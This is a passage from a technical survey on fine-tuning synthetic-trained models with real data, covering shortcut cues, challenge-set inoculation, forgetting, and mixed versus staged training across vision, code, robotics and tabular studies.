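3. The original score falls, whether or not the challenge score improves. The two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because their labels occur in different proportions or because one of them contains a misleading pattern.

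Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two networks on each of six challenge sets, using up to 1,000 examples. This reverses the direction of synthetic-to-real training, because people wrote the original data and scripts produced most of the challenge data. Five of the sets tested natural language inference, with MultiNLI as the original data. The sixth added misleading sentences to SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages.

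| Challenge | Change to the text | Effect on the challenge score | Effect on the original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap for one network | Stayed high |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap for one network | Stayed high |
| Spelling | Misspelled words | Little improvement | Little change |
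| Length | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little improvement | Little change |
| Numbers | New sentence pairs about quantities | 100 examples closed the gap for one network, 750 for the other | Fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | 400 examples closed over 60% of the gap for one network | Fell by 7% |

Accuracy on the synthetic data can fall because fine-tuning worked. If part of a model's accuracy came from a cue, the model loses that part when it stops using the cue. In the worked example, a detector that began at 95% and now ignores rims cannot score above 80% on renderings.

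The number problems show why a drop is not proof of success. Liu and colleagues doubted that a network could learn arithmetic from so few examples, so they looked for an easier way to solve the problems. The hypothesis contained "more than" or "less than" in 35% of the examples, and 95% of those had the label "neutral". Three rules based on these phrases gave the right label for 82% of the whole set. The networks may therefore have learned a new shortcut, which could have lowered their scores on MultiNLI, where the rules need not hold. A challenge set with only one label would be even more misleading, because a model could do well by always giving that label.

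If a network keeps its original score, it is also unclear what the network has learned. Every challenge example in the word-overlap set contains the added phrase "and true is true", so a network could learn to disregard that phrase and still rely on word overlap in ordinary sentences.

Adversarial SQuAD has a similar weakness, because the misleading sentence always comes last and a network can learn to skip it. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, designed a test that shuffles the sentences in each passage. Before fine-tuning, their model correctly answered 45% of the questions with a misleading sentence and 75% of the others. They found that fine-tuning on the examples where the model's answers varied most in quality during training caused less overfitting than fine-tuning on random examples.

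### The same exchange with tables

Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, applied inoculation to a model that decides whether a table of facts from Wikipedia supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Many of the answers could be predicted from the wording of the sentences. A model given only the sentences got 60.5% of the main test set right, compared with 74.9% for the full model.

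The researchers made two kinds of edited example. In one they changed the sentence, for instance by adding "not", and in the other they changed facts in the table. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the full model on 100 to 300 examples of each kind. These are the results with 100:

| Test examples | Fine-tuned on edited sentences | Fine-tuned on edited tables |
|---|---|---|
| Main original test set | 74.9% → 67.4% | 74.9% → 69.7% |
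| Original versions of the edited examples, none of them neutral | 68.9% → 68.1% | 72.0% → 66.1% |
| Edited examples in which the right answer changed | 51.5% → 57.9% | 44.0% → 50.4% |

Both copies became more accurate on examples where the right answer had changed, but less accurate on the main test set. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the full model had relied on patterns in the original data that no longer held in the edited examples.

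For the edited sentences (the middle row), much of the loss may come from the mix of labels instead. The researchers didn't edit neutral examples, so the model was fine-tuned on data without that label and probably became less likely to answer "neutral". Accuracy on the original non-neutral examples barely fell. About a third of the original test examples are neutral, so if the non-neutral ones in the middle row are typical, accuracy on neutral examples must have dropped by about 20 points to produce the overall loss.

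For the edited tables, the same calculation gives a drop of only about 4 points on neutral examples. Most of the overall drop in accuracy on these tables was on examples with the other two labels. This fits the loss of a cue better, although forgetting could also explain it.

### Estimating the cost from measured scores

The box experiment by Lubana and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the unavoidable loss of accuracy. On photographs in which a box indicated the class, their connectivity-based method scored 71.5% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 98.4%. The difference shows how much accuracy depended on the box, although it compares two ways of fine-tuning the same kind of model and is not a before-and-after measurement.

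Ordinary fine-tuning scored 75.7% on photographs without boxes, where the model had to recognise the object itself. If that is the best accuracy possible without the cue, 22.7 points of the drop (98.4 − 75.7) were unavoidable. The total drop was 26.9 points, which leaves 4.2 to explain. Of these, 1.6 points come from slightly worse recognition without boxes (74.1% instead of 75.7%). The other 2.6 come from the new model doing slightly worse with a box than without one.

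The next table shows the same calculation for the other two datasets, again with the cue in 60% of the original training images. In Dominoes, the cue is a picture of clothing joined to the photograph.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning, cue present | Connectivity-based, cue present | Difference | Estimated unavoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 71.5% | 26.9 points | 22.7 points |
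| CIFAR-100 | 99.2% | 65.0% | 34.2 points | 54.8 points |
| Dominoes | 96.8% | 64.9% | 31.9 points | 19.4 points |

On CIFAR-100 the model lost less accuracy than estimated, so it probably still used the box. Its accuracy without the box was only 42.7%, which supports this. On Dominoes the model lost 12.5 points more than estimated, so better training might have recovered some of its accuracy.

These estimates depend on how well the network recognises objects. A better network would score higher without the cue, which would shrink the estimated unavoidable drop in accuracy. The definition refers to the best possible accuracy, but an experiment can only measure the best achieved so far.

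### Losing accuracy when the cue adds nothing

Removing a cue can lower accuracy even if the core features fully determine the answer. A model could then be perfectly accurate without the cue, but with too few training examples it may not reach that accuracy. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) demonstrates this with linear regression.

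In their example, the target is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃ and the cue is *s* = *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃. The only training example has *z* = (1, 0, 0), so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and the analysis assumes that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. Without the cue, the weights on *z* are (2, 0, 0), and the sum of squares is 4. With the cue, the weights on *z* are (1, 0, 0) and the weight on *s* is 1, which reduces the sum to 2.

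Replacing *s* with its formula shows what the model with the cue has in effect learned:

*z*₁ + *s* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃.

With the cue, the model learns the correct weight for *z*₂, which never varied in training, and a weight with the wrong sign for *z*₃. Removing the cue sets both weights to zero, which increases the error on test data where *z*₂ varies most and reduces it where *z*₃ varies most. The cue adds no information about *y* beyond the core features, but it affects the weights that the training data does not determine.

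This argument applies to accuracy on the synthetic data, because the cue is still related to the core features in the renderings. It is not a reason to keep a cue that loses this relation in photographs.

Khani and Liang also compared models with and without a cue on three datasets. In the first, a network decided whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the cue. In the second, a network identified the left of two handwritten digits, with the label of the right digit as the cue. In the third, a simpler model judged whether a comment was toxic, with terms such as "gay" or "Muslim" as the cue. Each model had only 500 or 1,000 labelled examples.

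| Task | With the cue | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Digits | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Toxic comments | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

In self-training, a model with access to the cue labelled extra examples, and a new model without access to it trained on those examples as well as the original ones. This recovered all of the lost accuracy on digits, most of it on lipstick and about half on toxic comments. Some of the loss on comments was unavoidable, because certain comments are toxic towards one group but not another, so a model needs the identity term to classify them. More labelled data also narrowed the gap on digits.

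Accuracy changed much more within some groups than it did on average. Without the cue, accuracy on celebrities who wore earrings but no lipstick rose from 33.3% to 59.1%, while accuracy on those who wore both fell from 95.0% to 84.1%. The average fell because most people in the data follow the usual pattern, in which earrings and lipstick go together.

An article by the Stanford AI Lab suggests different remedies for different causes. If the core features are too noisy, more informative inputs, such as sharper images, help. If removing the cue has also damaged core features, a better removal method helps. If the training data are too sparse, more varied data help, and these can include unlabelled examples.

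### What drives forgetting

Recent studies of language models suggest that much apparent forgetting begins as an adjustment to answers common in the new data. Luo and colleagues found that their model quickly became less likely to produce expressions missing from the fine-tuning text. They traced this to the difference between the old and new probabilities of each next symbol. In their simplified linear model, this difference sets the size of the first training step.

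Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a model can recover some old knowledge without further training on it. They taught a small transformer facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled group B's. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

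A simplified model explains this sequence. The internal representations of all the people have a component in common, of strength *α*. A training step on a new person therefore also moves the representation *h* of an old one, at a rate of approximately

d*h*/d*t* = −*α* × (average error gradient for the new people).

The whole group moves together towards the new answers. This hides the old facts but leaves the differences between people mostly intact. The network also rescales each representation to a fixed length, so a large common shift reduces the information that distinguishes one person from another. Once the model has learned the new facts, it needs that information to get them right, so training reverses the shift. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep building up and cause the lasting loss. When the new answers resembled those of both groups, the model forgot gradually, without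 the collapse and recovery.

If a scratch detector behaved similarly, a test early in fine-tuning could overstate the permanent damage. The 2025 paper *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* uses "spurious forgetting" for lost performance that a change to the model can restore because the knowledge is still there. The term is unrelated to spurious patterns. *SEFE* (2025) uses "superficial forgetting" for a partly similar effect, without assuming that the knowledge survives or can be recovered.

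Answers missing from the new data can also cause damage that is hard to repair. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, studied the output weights that a language model uses to score each possible next token (a word or part of one). For a token *t*, the gradient for these weights is

(*p*ₜ − 1)*h* if *t* is the correct next token, and *p*ₜ*h* otherwise,

where *p*ₜ is the probability the model gives to the token and *h* represents the context. If a token never appears in the new text, every step pushes its score down. Each push is tiny, but the common optimiser Adam scales steps by the recent size of the gradients, so a small and steady push can move a weight as far as a large one.

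Han and colleagues trained models on Korean text while freezing the output weights with the smallest typical gradients, which belong mainly to rare tokens. This prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five settings and did not impair learning of the Korean text. Editing the weights after training recovered less than 5%. A single constant can correct a two-label detector for a new mix of labels, but a model with thousands of possible answers may need protection from forgetting during training.

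Higher learning rates also cause much more forgetting. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning on satellite images left CLIP with 55.0% of its earlier accuracy on other images at the lowest of four learning rates and 3.7% at the highest. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, with diminishing returns. The learning rate used in pretraining matters too. According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), lowering it late in pretraining makes the model's loss rise more steeply when its weights change, and the model then forgets more at the same fine-tuning learning rate.

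Fine-tuning can do more damage when the new material resembles the old. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measured how far the representations of other entities drifted while a language model learned new facts. The drift reached about 11% when the new facts concerned entities with meaningful names, and about 5% when random identifiers replaced the names. Teaching a scratch detector to ignore reflections might therefore impair its recognition of scratches that look like reflections more than its recognition of dents.

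*RL's Razor* (2025) proposes a general predictor of forgetting, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers of the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between this divergence and forgetting on other tasks, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The divergence is especially hard to interpret when fine-tuning removes a shortcut, because the detector has to change its answers on photographs that contradict the shortcut. This increases the divergence even if the detector forgets nothing.

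### When the synthetic score still matters

If a detector will be used only on photographs, losing the accuracy it got from rims in renderings does no harm. Accuracy on synthetic data still matters when the renderings include real cases that are missing from the photographs.

An example of how this can happen comes from optical flow, the task of estimating how each point in an image moves between two video frames. In *Learning optical flow from still images*, Aleotti, Poggi and Mattoccia (2021) trained a network on computer-generated scenes and then on 20,000 image pairs made from real photographs. They estimated the depth of the scene in each photograph and calculated how it would look from a slightly different position, so the pairs combined real images with artificial motion.

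This further training reduced the average error on KITTI 2015, a set of real driving scenes, from 5.62 to 3.42 pixels. On Sintel, a computer-generated test set, the error rose from 1.64 to 1.88 pixels on the simpler version and from 2.83 to 3.23 on the other. The synthetic training data did not include Sintel, so these figures measure performance on computer-generated images in general.

Some of the loss on Sintel may have been avoidable, because part of it probably came from kinds of motion missing from the training data. In the image pairs made from photographs, only the camera moved. When Aleotti and colleagues trained a network only on such pairs, adding independently moving objects to them cut its error on the simpler version of Sintel from 2.63 to 2.35 pixels. Its error on the real scenes of KITTI 2015 also fell, from 3.81 to 3.65.

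KITTI also covers a narrow range of motion, mostly driving forwards and steering. A better KITTI score is good evidence that a model will work better on a car, but weaker evidence for a drone, which may move in ways that appear only in the synthetic scenes.

Rare defects raise the same problem in the factory. If one part in a thousand has a hairline crack, a detector that can no longer find these cracks loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on real photographs. A random test set of 500 photographs has about a 61% chance of containing no such crack, so renderings may be the only practical way to test whether the detector can still find them.

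That test should use renderings in which rims appear equally often on cracked and undamaged parts, so that relying on rims doesn't help the detector. The tester should also reset the decision threshold to suit the mix of labels. Suppose adding or removing rims doesn't change the detector's answers. If the detector still misses more cracks than a model that was trained on the same renderings but with random rims, and that hasn't been fine-tuned, the likely cause is forgetting.

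## Real data after synthetic data, or both together

A developer with many renderings and few photographs can train on the renderings first and then fine-tune on the photographs. The alternative is mixed training, which uses both throughout and minimises

*L* = *αL*_real + (1 − *α*)*L*_synthetic,

where the mixing ratio *α* sets how much the real examples count.

The linear model with two inputs illustrates the risk of mixing. Suppose the core feature agrees with the label in 90% of all examples, while the cue always agrees with the label in renderings but only by chance in photographs. Long fine-tuning on plenty of photographs gives the core feature a weight of 0.8 and the cue a weight of 0. Mixed training with *α* = 0.5 gives weights of 0.71 and 0.21. With *α* = 0.05 the weights are 0.18 and 0.81, so the model follows the cue whenever the two inputs disagree.

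Fine-tuning has a different weakness, because its last stage uses only photographs and a network can memorise a handful of them without learning much. Larger networks, unlike this linear model, may also apply different rules to synthetic and real data.

### Real bugs in a second phase

The bug detector that He and colleagues trained on injected bugs was correct in only 3% of its alarms on real code. To fix this, they trained in two phases, starting from CuBERT, a 340-million-parameter network that other researchers had pretrained on source code.

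For variable misuse, where a programmer has written the wrong variable name, the first phase used 147,409 correct functions and an equal number with an injected bug. The second used 626 real bugs and 118,888 correct functions, or about 190 correct functions for each buggy one. The second phase changed both the kind of bug and the proportion of buggy functions. To separate the effects of these changes, He and colleagues trained several other detectors on parts or variants of the same data.

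| Training | Variable misuse (precision, recall) | Wrong operator (precision, recall) |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 3.4%, 35.4% | 9.7%, 49.1% |
| Second phase only | 0%, 0% | 47.7%, 25.9% |
| Data from both phases mixed | 5.7%, 24.1% | 13.0%, 41.6% |
| Two phases, injected bugs in both | 35.6%, 6.3% | 26.9%, 5.9% |
| Two phases, real bugs in the second | 64.8%, 13.7% | 52.3%, 44.0% |

The test set for variable misuse contained 336 real bugs and 61,539 correct functions. The detector trained only on the first phase found 119 bugs and raised about 3,350 false alarms. The two-phase detector found 46 bugs and raised 25 false alarms. The detector trained only on the second phase labelled every function as correct, presumably because 626 bugs were too few to learn the task from.

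Much of the gain in precision came from the mix of labels. When the second phase used a realistic mix but still had injected bugs, precision on variable misuse rose from 3.4% to 35.6%. Replacing those bugs with real ones then roughly doubled both precision and recall. The mix stayed the same, so it cannot explain this further gain.

Mixing the data did much worse than training in two phases, but this was a weak form of mixing. Real bugs made up only 0.4% of the bugs in the pooled data, and about 36% of the functions were buggy, far more than in practice. He and colleagues did not try giving the real bugs more weight. A different decision threshold would not have closed the gap. Average precision, which covers all thresholds, was three to four times as high for the two-phase detectors as for the mixed ones on two types of bug. On a third type, swapped arguments, two-phase training had no clear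 advantage by this measure.

The experiment measured the detectors' performance on real bugs but not their reliance on a shortcut. The real bugs may have taught the detectors not to rely on some telltale mark of the injected ones, or they may have supplied kinds of bug that the script never produced. He et al. chose not to score the detectors on injected bugs, because such bugs do not reflect practical use, so any loss of performance on synthetic data from the second phase is unknown.

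They checked the result on code from 1,118 other projects. Of 100 randomly chosen warnings about variable misuse, 50 pointed to bugs, 10 pointed to poor code such as unused variables, and 40 were false alarms.

### Balanced pictures before biased photographs

Sometimes real photographs contain a false correlation, and developers use synthetic pictures to correct it. In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) argue that mixing the two can create a new shortcut.

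Suppose a collection has 95 photographs of waterbirds on water and 5 on land, along with 95 of landbirds on land and 5 on water. A developer adds 90 generated pictures of waterbirds on land and 90 of landbirds on water, so that all four combinations are equally common. The background alone no longer predicts the type of bird, but it still does when combined with whether the picture is a photograph or generated. All the generated pictures with water show landbirds, while 95% of the photographs with water show waterbirds. A network that detects the generator's artifacts as well as the background can classify 370 of the 380 pictures correctly without using the bird.

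Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding generated pictures can never fully remove this problem. With *b* for the background and *g* for the source,

*P*(*y* | *b*, *g*) ≠ *P*(*y*),

whatever pictures the developer adds. The reason is simple: the photographs themselves stay the same, so the background still predicts the bird among them.

Qraitem and colleagues' method trains first on generated pictures in which every combination is equally common, and then on the photographs. Each stage uses only one source, so the source cannot help to predict the label. However, the theorem alone does not show that this order is better, because the photographs in the second stage are as biased as before. Any advantage must come from the weights learned in the first stage. Qraitem and colleagues acknowledge that the network may relearn the bias, and they suggest combining their method with others that correct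 for it during fine-tuning.

They compared the alternatives on SpuCo Animals, a collection of dog and bird photographs in which the background matched the class in 95% to 99.9% of the training images. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the combination of class and background that the model classifies least accurately. *Balanced accuracy* is the average accuracy over all combinations.

| Training | Worst group, photographs | Balanced, photographs | Worst group, generated pictures |
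|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 30.6% | 68.1% | not reported |
| Generated pictures only | 51.2% | 77.0% | not reported |
| Mixed, generated pictures fill the gaps | 59.5% | 75.6% | 68.7% |
| Mixed, with a balanced generated set | 48.9% | 76.8% | 80.7% |
| Photographs, then generated pictures | 59.6% | 82.8% | not reported |
| Generated pictures, then photographs | 72.6% | 83.4% | 89.2% |

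Reversing the order of the two stages lowered worst-group accuracy by 13 points but average accuracy by less than one point. Worst-group accuracy is fairly direct evidence about the shortcut, since the worst group is usually one in which the cue is misleading. But a rare group can also be difficult for other reasons, so the measure is not a counterfactual test.

The two-stage model was also the most accurate on generated pictures, even though it had trained on photographs last. Without its score from before fine-tuning, we can't tell how much accuracy on generated pictures it lost.

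Balancing the synthetic data in the first stage was important. On a dataset of celebrity faces, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% with photographs alone, 69.6% when the synthetic data had the same bias as the photographs, and 82.3% when the synthetic data was balanced.

Better training methods can also reduce the disadvantage of mixing real and synthetic data. Averaged over three datasets, mixed training with a balanced synthetic set scored 52.6% in the worst group. Adding a method that corrects for the combination of background and source raised this to 69.0%, close to the 70.3% of plain two-stage training.

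#### Adapting the generator

Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* that the two-stage method can fail when the photographs are extremely biased. They tested it on three collections and on versions of them in which 99.9% of the training images fitted the false pattern.

They also changed both stages. The image generator Stable Diffusion often drew water when they asked for a waterbird on land, so they fine-tuned it on real images from each group. They got the best results with a separate generator for each cluster of similar images. In the second stage, they retrained only the last layer of the classifier on photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the original and extremely biased versions of the dataset.

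| Training | Birds (Waterbirds) | Hair colour (CelebA) | Gender (UTKFace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 63.7%, 29.0% | 47.8%, 31.7% | 74.3%, 31.0% |
| From Fake to Real | 69.5%, 57.3% | 68.9%, 22.8% | 67.4%, 55.0% |
| Standard generator, last-layer retraining | 74.6%, 69.9% | 76.4%, 77.1% | 62.0%, 67.8% |
| Clustered generators, last-layer retraining | 88.1%, 84.2% | 84.1%, 81.8% | 76.0%, 60.5% |

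On the extremely biased version of CelebA, From Fake to Real did worse than training on photographs alone. Last-layer retraining avoided this drop. Salman and colleagues found that last-layer retraining corrected a shortcut less well than full fine-tuning, but in their experiment the shortcut came from the first stage. Here the first stage is balanced and the photographs carry the shortcut, so freezing the lower layers protects the features learned from balanced pictures. The comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing, because Basu and colleagues also filtered the generated pictures and used a different training loss.

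Generated pictures were most useful when the training data had almost no real photographs that contradicted the shortcut. On the original datasets, Group-DRO, which concentrates training on the worst-performing group, scored 91.4%, 88.9% and 81.6% without synthetic data. With extreme bias, its scores fell to between 23.5% and 30.5%. Adapting the generators did not always help. On the extremely biased version of UTKFace, the standard generator gave better results, and Basu and colleagues found that many of the adapted generators' pictures of rare groups were irrelevant.

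### Robots trained in simulation and reality

Mixed training did better in a robotics experiment. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block into a target position using images from two cameras. A person controlled the arm to record 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations, and a planning program produced 500 or 2,000 simulated ones. The researchers trained policies, networks that choose the robot's actions, on several ratios of real to simulated data and tested each policy in 20 real trials.

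| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

With 150 real demonstrations, the policy trained only on real data succeeded in all 20 trials, so adding simulated data could not raise the success rate. Choosing the best of several mixtures after testing somewhat overstates the benefit of mixed training, but with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture beat the policy trained only on real data. Mixtures with even a small share of real data did much better than simulation alone.

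Wei and colleagues then found that mixed training did better than the usual sequence of training in simulation and fine-tuning on real data. Fine-tuning a mixed-trained policy further on real demonstrations did not consistently help, perhaps because the policy began to memorise them. The same patterns appeared when they replaced the real robot with a second simulator, which allowed 200 trials per policy.

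*Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a two-stage method for training robot models that take images and language as input. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate simulated and real demonstrations together. In the second, it practises by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning) while continuing to train on real demonstrations. Keeping real data in both stages improved performance on the real robot. Without simulated demonstrations in the first stage, the model had learned almost nothing after more than three million practice steps.

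#### When recognising the source helps

Policies that performed well in the real world could distinguish simulation from reality. Wei and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four policies to predict whether each input was simulated or real. The classifiers were 100% accurate on the policies' representation of the input and 74% to 93% accurate on the final layer. The policies had therefore kept information about the source of the input almost up to the point where they output an action.

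This information was useful because the right action depended on the source. The simulator used simplified physics that ignored momentum, so the block responded differently to the same push. The planning program also pushed more efficiently than the person did.

The experiments with two simulators tested this explanation. When the simulators' physics differed, making them look identical reduced the success rate, and giving the policy a label for the source restored it. When the physics matched, making them look identical improved performance. Recognising the source therefore helped only when the two sources required different actions.

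Simulated data still contributed to real performance. In a real trial, most of a policy's actions resembled actions from real demonstrations, even though its training data contained ten times as many simulated demonstrations. The policy seemed to rely on simulated data mainly in situations that the real demonstrations did not cover. Real data also helped more per demonstration. In the experiments with two simulators, doubling the demonstrations from the simulator under test reduced the squared error of the predicted actions by about 33%, while doubling those from the other simulator reduced it by about 18%.

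Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, give a mathematical account of this balance. They study diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into an action. At each step, the best policy for the mixed data averages a correction based on the real demonstrations and one based on the simulated ones. The weight on the real correction is

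*αp*_real / (*αp*_real + (1 − *α*)*p*_sim),

where *p*_real and *p*_sim measure how closely the current situation and action match the demonstrations from each source.

With *α* = 0.5, there are three cases:

- If the network represents simulated and real scenes completely differently, *p*_sim is close to zero in a real scene. The weight on real data is then close to 1, and the policy learns nothing from simulation.
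- If it represents them identically, *p*_sim can equal *p*_real. The weight is then 0.5, and the policy may choose actions that suit the simulator but not the real robot.
- If the representations are similar but still distinguishable, *p*_sim might be a quarter of *p*_real. The weight is then 0.8, so real data dominate but simulation still contributes.

In a small artificial task, the similarity of the representations explained about 50% of the variation in error, and the mixing ratio explained about 20%. On robot tasks with 50 target demonstrations and about 3,000 simulated ones, a method that made the representations more similar while preserving information about the source raised success rates by roughly another 20%. Three earlier techniques, each serving mainly one of these aims, often gave unstable or marginal gains.

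None of these robot studies tested for a shortcut based on a particular visual cue. They measured task success, and their tests of source recognition do not show whether a policy relied on a cue such as the colour of the simulated table. Recognising the source can also be legitimate.

### Continued training on real tables

Models that make predictions from tables, such as hospital records or loan applications, are often first trained only on synthetic data. TabPFNv2, released in 2025, is a network trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. Given a new table in which some rows have labels, it predicts the labels of the other rows without changing its weights.

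Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-TabPFN*, continued its training on 71 real tables from the public collections OpenML and Kaggle. They used a very low learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁷, and penalised changes to the weights by adding

(*k*/2) ‖*w* − *w*₀‖²

to the loss. Here *w*₀ is the set of weights after synthetic training and *k* = 0.003. The penalty was meant to prevent forgetting, though it could also preserve a shortcut, since it pulls all the weights back towards their earlier values.

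On 29 other real tables, the average normalised score rose from 0.954 to 0.976. The score is based on how well a model ranks examples by their probability of having a given label. It is scaled on each table from 0 for the worst of the compared methods to 1 for the best, so the gain is relative to those methods.

More real data did not always help. About 97,000 tables from the web made performance worse, while 658 tables from software projects improved it, though less than the 71 chosen by hand. The web tables had about 100 rows on average, while the hand-chosen ones had more than 10,000. With the hand-chosen tables, the gain grew as Garg and colleagues raised the number of rows per training step from 2,048 to 20,000. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the tables' length rather than from their being real. Continued training on long synthetic tables would have separated these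 explanations, but they did not report such a test.

They trained in two stages instead of mixing the data because they could start from an existing model, and they did not compare the two approaches. They also did not test for a shortcut, and after the second stage they reported performance only on real tables.

Later models differ in whether they train on real data. The standard version of Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) trains only on synthetic tables, but a second version, trained further on 43 real tables, scores higher. *TabPFN-Wide* (2025) continues training on new synthetic tables to prepare the model for data with many more columns, and warns that such sequential training can also cause forgetting. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes some models pretrained on real tables and others pretrained only on synthetic ones,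 including TabFM, which uses hundreds of millions of synthetic tables.

Better synthetic data can make up for the lack of a training stage on real data. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 35 million synthetic tables and no real ones. Without any tuning, it outperformed a tuned ensemble of TabPFN-2.5 models that had trained on real tables. The new model also had a different architecture and training method, but its synthetic data clearly contributed, since the same model did substantially worse when trained on tables from an older, less varied generator.

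### Random textures before predictive ones

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested whether early training can protect a network from a shortcut that appears later. In their simplest experiment, networks had to recognise four shapes filled with four textures. In the main training images, the texture was a strong cue to the shape. Some networks first trained on images with random textures, so the cue was visible from the start but did not yet predict the label.

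The main test used *conflict images*, in which the texture pointed to the wrong shape. Because this test is counterfactual, it directly measures how much the model relies on texture.

| Training of a small convolutional network | Accuracy when texture and shape agree as in training | Accuracy on conflict images | Conflict images classified by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive textures throughout | 89.4% | 5.6% | 87.9% |
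| Random textures first | 87.7% | 81.2% | 10.2% |

Starting with random textures prevented most of the reliance on the cue and lowered performance on ordinary images by less than two points. Lowering the image quality in early training while leaving the texture predictive worked less well.

The protection did not last in a harder task. Park and colleagues laid textures over CIFAR-10 photographs. They first trained networks on images whose texture matched the object 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes. On images whose texture and object conflicted, these networks classified 30.5% correctly and followed the texture in 6.8%. After one pass through new training data in which the texture strongly predicted the object, they classified 4.7% correctly and followed the texture in 82.7%. After 48 passes, they followed the texture every time.

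One likely reason for the difference is how well the networks had already learned the core feature. Suppose the core feature contributes 1.0 to the score in the linear model and the cue contributes nothing. If the cue then starts to agree with every label, the weights do not change because the error is already zero. But if the core feature contributes only 0.3, the remaining error of 0.7 drives further learning. If the cue's input is three times as large as the core feature's, its contribution grows nine times as fast. Training then ends with 0.37 from the core feature and 0.63 from the cue, so a misleading cue outweighs the core feature and produces a wrong answer.

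These experiments used only artificial or artificially altered images, so they do not directly compare synthetic training with real fine-tuning. They are still relevant to From Fake to Real, which also uses balanced data before data that contain a shortcut. Training on balanced data first can protect a network from a biased second stage, but the protection may be temporary.

### Why the best order differs

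The studies disagree partly because they tested different problems.

| Study | Order that did better | Where the false correlation was | Test of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Synthetic, then real | Not identified | None |
| Qraitem and colleagues | Synthetic, then real | Real photographs | Worst-group accuracy |
| Wei and colleagues | Mixed | Not identified | None |
| Garg and colleagues | No comparison | Not identified | None |
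| Park and colleagues | Random cue first, compared with a predictive cue throughout | Later training images | Conflict images |

One difference is whether the correct output depends on the source of the data. A waterbird has the same label in a photograph and in a generated picture, so a classifier doesn't need to use the source. If it does, it can learn separate rules for the two kinds of picture, and what it learns from generated pictures may not carry over to photographs. Training in stages makes separate rules harder to learn. A robot, by contrast, may need to push differently in simulation and in reality, and mixed training lets it learn both behaviors while sharing what they have in common. The experiments by Wei and colleagues are the strongest evidence for this explanation, because making the simulators look alike had opposite effects depending on whether their physics matched.

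The amount of real data also affects the choice. When real examples are few, a final stage that uses only them can lead to memorisation, which favours mixing. But a few real examples have little influence when simply pooled with synthetic data, which favours a separate stage or a higher proportion of real data. Wei and colleagues tried several ratios, whereas He and colleagues pooled their data without reweighting it. Mixing may therefore have failed for bug detectors more because of the ratio than the order. The second phase also had the advantage of a realistic mix of labels, which the pooled data lacked.

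The choice also depends on which data contain the shortcut. If a cue is misleading only in renderings, photographs that contradict it are good data for the last stage of training. If the photographs also contain a false correlation, finishing with them can restore the shortcut, as happened on the extremely biased version of CelebA. Mixing in balanced renderings does not necessarily solve this, because a network that can tell photographs from renderings can still use the correlation on photographs.

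For the scratch detector, the correct label does not depend on whether an image is real or synthetic, and the rim is misleading only in the renderings. Fine-tuning on photographs last is therefore the more natural choice, provided that there are enough of them and that some show rims on undamaged parts. With only a few dozen photographs, mixed training that gives them extra weight might work better. This remains uncertain because none of these studies compared fine-tuning last with mixed training at a well-chosen ratio on a cue known to mislead only in the synthetic data.

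## Choices that decide how much is removed and how much is kept

A developer who fine-tunes the scratch detector on photographs must choose which weights to change and by how much, and which examples and labels to use. Some of these choices weaken the rim rule, some preserve the detector's other abilities, and several preserve both the rule and those abilities.

### Which weights to change

Kirichenko and colleagues tested last-layer retraining on four datasets in which a cue predicts the label for most training examples. In Waterbirds, only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the "wrong" background. The researchers fitted the new last layer to a small set in which every combination of label and cue was equally common.

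| Dataset (cue) | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
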